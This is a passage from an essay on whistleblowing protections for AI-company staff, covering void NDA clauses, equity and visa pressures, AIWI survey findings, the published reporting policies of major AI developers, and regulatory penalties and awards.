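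The remaining doubt matters more to workers with large equity holdings. If a researcher has $3 million in unvested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that reporting will cost her all of it, her expected loss is $150,000. She usually earns nothing by reporting a safety concern, whereas someone who ignores a noncompete gets a better job.

The Glassdoor results also come from a much easier kind of disclosure. An unhappy employee can post an anonymous review in ten minutes, and any of hundreds of colleagues could have written it. Far fewer people could have written the evaluator's report to the Attorney General, so she would be easier to identify. Voiding her NDA might therefore change her behaviour less than the state laws changed reviews, though nobody has yet measured this for AI staff.

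### What AI staff know about reporting

AIWI, the organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, has surveyed staff at the leading developers. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in 2025 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

- 55% did not know about, or could not find, an internal whistleblowing policy that their company said it had.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
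- Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that government would understand a concern or act on it.

These figures warrant caution because Koch gave no sample size and AIWI sent survey links through its own network, which may include more worried people than a typical laboratory does. AIWI also campaigns for better protection. The results predate SB 53 and its hotline for covered employees, so awareness may have improved since.

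AIWI has since prepared a more careful survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To catch impostors, the survey includes questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

### Pressures that remain when a clause is void

Voiding a clause helps most with equity that has already vested. If OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement had been void, the company would have had no contractual basis for cancelling the shares of someone who refused to stay silent. But a worker normally loses unvested equity when she loses her job, whatever her NDA says, and she can recover it only under a rule against retaliation.

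Workers may also keep quiet to protect their access to share sales. Staff at a private company often can't sell their shares unless the company arranges a sale, and the company may decide who takes part. A worker with shares worth $2 million on paper might keep quiet until the next sale even if no one threatens her, and voiding her NDA wouldn't change that. A stock market listing lets workers sell without the company arranging it, once any restrictions on employees' sales have ended, so the pressure should ease at Anthropic but remain at OpenAI.

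When a clause is clearly void, the company's lawyers have less reason to sue and the worker's lawyer has a shorter argument to make, so legal costs fall somewhat but don't disappear. Thomas Le Bonniec, who reviewed Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor, had signed an NDA that threatened "monetary damages" and made no exception for regulators. "I thought I may end up broke for the rest of my life," he said in a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried in 2023. He eventually went public anyway. A lawyer could have told him which parts of the NDA were void but couldn't have assured him that nobody would sue.

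A worker on an employer-sponsored visa who is fired typically has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave the country, while a retaliation claim can take years. The company can fire her whether or not she signed an NDA, so voiding the NDA doesn't remove that threat. A court order restoring her job would help if it came quickly enough, as would the temporary right to stay that Gitau and colleagues propose.

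Reputation matters because the field is small. Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are close enough to the most serious risks to see them clearly. He paraphrased one survey respondent as expecting "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Anonymity protects a whistleblower better than any change to her contract, because another laboratory that knows what she did can decide not to hire her without giving a reason, and she can rarely prove why.

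Even a worker who does not fear her employer may stay silent if she doubts that the government will act. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the belief that nobody will act "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing" and recommends that agencies hire technical experts, acknowledge reports by a fixed date and tell the worker what happened. EU law already requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months.

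Some evidence suggests that visible enforcement encourages reports. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) found that OSHA received more tips from workers after regulators issued press releases. The extra tips led to more inspections and fewer injuries. The effect was larger in counties where employees had stronger legal protection, so publicity and protection seem to work best together. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI might encourage AI workers in the same way, though it is too early to know.

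Some of the pessimism may also be mistaken. AIWI looked at six public cases of named AI and technology whistleblowers and found that the company changed something in each one. But people are more likely to hear about reports that achieved something, so an evaluator can't estimate her own chances from these cases.

### Carve-outs and notices that workers can use

A carve-out should correct a worker's mistaken belief that she can't report a concern before she acts on that belief. Many carve-outs state only that the agreement doesn't limit "rights protected by law", which is accurate but nearly useless to someone who doesn't know what the law protects. A better one would state that she may give information about a suspected violation or a safety danger to any government agency or legislator, without telling the company before or afterwards, and may keep any whistleblower award.

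The rest of the contract has to be consistent with the carve-out. Most separation agreements at Activision Blizzard, a video game company, included a carve-out for the SEC. The agreements also required former employees to notify the company before answering an agency's request for information. The SEC decided that this requirement undermined its rule, and Activision settled in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing.

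OSHA, which handles many federal whistleblower complaints, checks for similar problems when it reviews settlements. According to the National Law Review, it objects to terms that make workers give up government awards, and to fixed damages far larger than the harm a breach would cause. It asks the parties to remove such terms, display a statement of the worker's rights prominently in the agreement, or both. OSHA might have objected to the damages Meta demanded from Sarah Wynn-Williams, $50,000 per critical remark, if it had reviewed her agreement.

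Notices of rights work only if people read them at the right time. SB 53 requires frontier developers to notify covered employees of their rights, through workplace postings or once a year in writing. But the noncompete experiment suggests that what a company tells people after they leave may influence them more than the original contract. A company that reminds departing staff of their NDA should explain the carve-out in the same letter, in equally plain words.

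### What the companies have published

The leading developers now publish more about raising concerns than they did in 2024. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes survey answers from several of them, and two have since published new policies.

| Company | Public policy | Reports to regulators | Deadlines for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, updated January 2026 | Allowed without notice to the company | Two business days to acknowledge misconduct reports and usually 30 days for an update; none for AI safety concerns |
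| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its own safety framework, December 2025 | Protected, according to its survey answer | No survey answer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct; other policies are internal | Protected, according to its survey answer | Seven days to acknowledge and 90 days for an outcome, according to its survey answer |
| xAI | None, according to its survey answer | Protected, according to its survey answer | None, according to its survey answer |

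OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the clearest of these. It tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and names the SEC, Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. It also mentions reports of "potentially catastrophic safety issues". A product manager who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 therefore has OpenAI's assurance that she may report a danger that breaks no law, which California's statutes don't give her.

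The policy is weaker on what happens inside the company. OpenAI investigates misconduct, but says its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation. The review covers whether the right people made the decision with enough information. An evaluator who thinks the decision was dangerous may get only a confirmation that the right people made it. Outside the EU, the policy's definition of personnel doesn't mention former employees, the people most likely to have signed an exit agreement.

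Anthropic's policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. AIWI points out that it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy and doesn't cover other violations of law. Anthropic told the institute that its contracts contain no terms that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said theirs limit only public disclosure. xAI didn't answer that question.

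In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), reviewers scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each received 10 for explaining employees' rights to report externally, but averaged only 4.7 to 4.9 overall. Meta averaged 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Anthropic scored zero for making its policy accessible, though that score appears to predate the policy the company published in December.

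### Penalties, awards and legal advice

If a company loses nothing by including a void term, it has little reason to remove it. *Deterring Unenforceable Terms*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, argues that companies that write standard contracts can check whether a term is enforceable far more easily than the people who sign them. It therefore proposes penalising companies that include clearly unenforceable terms.

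The SEC already does this for securities reports, but its fines have not stopped the practice. In 2023, eight years after the KBR case, Bloomberg reviewed confidentiality agreements in recent company filings and found at least a dozen without an exception for the SEC. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer, told Bloomberg that "some companies are going to roll the dice" until fines grow.

O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025) describes a January 2025 announcement that the Justice Department's antitrust division may also count a restrictive NDA against a company when deciding on charges or recommending a sentence. That could frighten a company more than a fine would, but it applies to antitrust crimes, not to dangerous models.

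A penalty limited to *clearly* void terms would also not cover the evaluator's hardest case, in which her company has broken no law and no statute protects her report. Lawyers can honestly disagree about whether her NDA is enforceable in that case, so a legislature would have to ban such terms before it could fairly punish companies for using them.

Whistleblower awards can offset lost pay, but few AI workers could count on one. By March 2026, the SEC under Paul Atkins had brought only one AI-related fraud case, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The SEC's awards averaged about $1.25 million in fiscal 2025, less than many researchers hold in unvested equity.

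Independent legal advice does more for a worker who is still deciding whether to report. A lawyer can tell her which clauses are void, which agency to approach and how to describe the problem. Koch recalled a former Google employee whose emails happened to include the word "fraud", which later helped the employee claim whistleblower protection.

AIWI lists lawyers who may take AI cases without charge, offers grants for legal defence, and runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask technical experts questions without revealing confidential information. Workers can use these services only if they have heard of them. To help its staff get good advice, a company could pay for a few hours with a lawyer of the worker's choice, as British employers often do when they settle a claim.

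### Whether clear policies are enough

The companies have a reasonable case for relying on policies. A policy can cover dangers that no statute mentions, and a company can change it in a week, while Congress might take years to change a law. Most workers would also rather fix a problem internally than become whistleblowers. Koch cites SEC figures showing that more than 70% of people who reported to the agency had raised the matter internally first. Companies may also fear that broad legal protection would expose their secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have made this argument when lobbying against whistleblower provisions, although Anthropic supported SB 53.

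But a policy does little for staff who don't know about it, and it may contradict what they signed. When Bloomberg asked Block, a payments company, about an NDA with no exception for regulators, a spokesperson pointed to the company's code of conduct, which lets employees communicate with government agencies. An employee who fears a lawsuit will probably look at her contract before the code of conduct.

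She may also have trouble enforcing the company's policy against retaliation. She could argue that the policy had become part of her employment contract, but companies commonly write their handbooks to prevent that. If no statute covers her report either, she may have no grounds to sue for retaliation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how much can depend on the company's interpretation of its own policy. The policy forbids retaliation but lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and the "outside authorities" it refers to are government bodies, not evaluators such as METR. OpenAI could therefore dismiss someone over contacts with METR and say that it had followed the policy.

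Companies could make their case more convincing by publishing how many concerns staff raised, how many led to changes, and how many people complained of retaliation. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures. Companies could also copy the policy's promise about outside authorities into every NDA and exit agreement. A company that means to keep the promise would lose almost nothing by adding it, and a worker could show the signed agreement to a judge.
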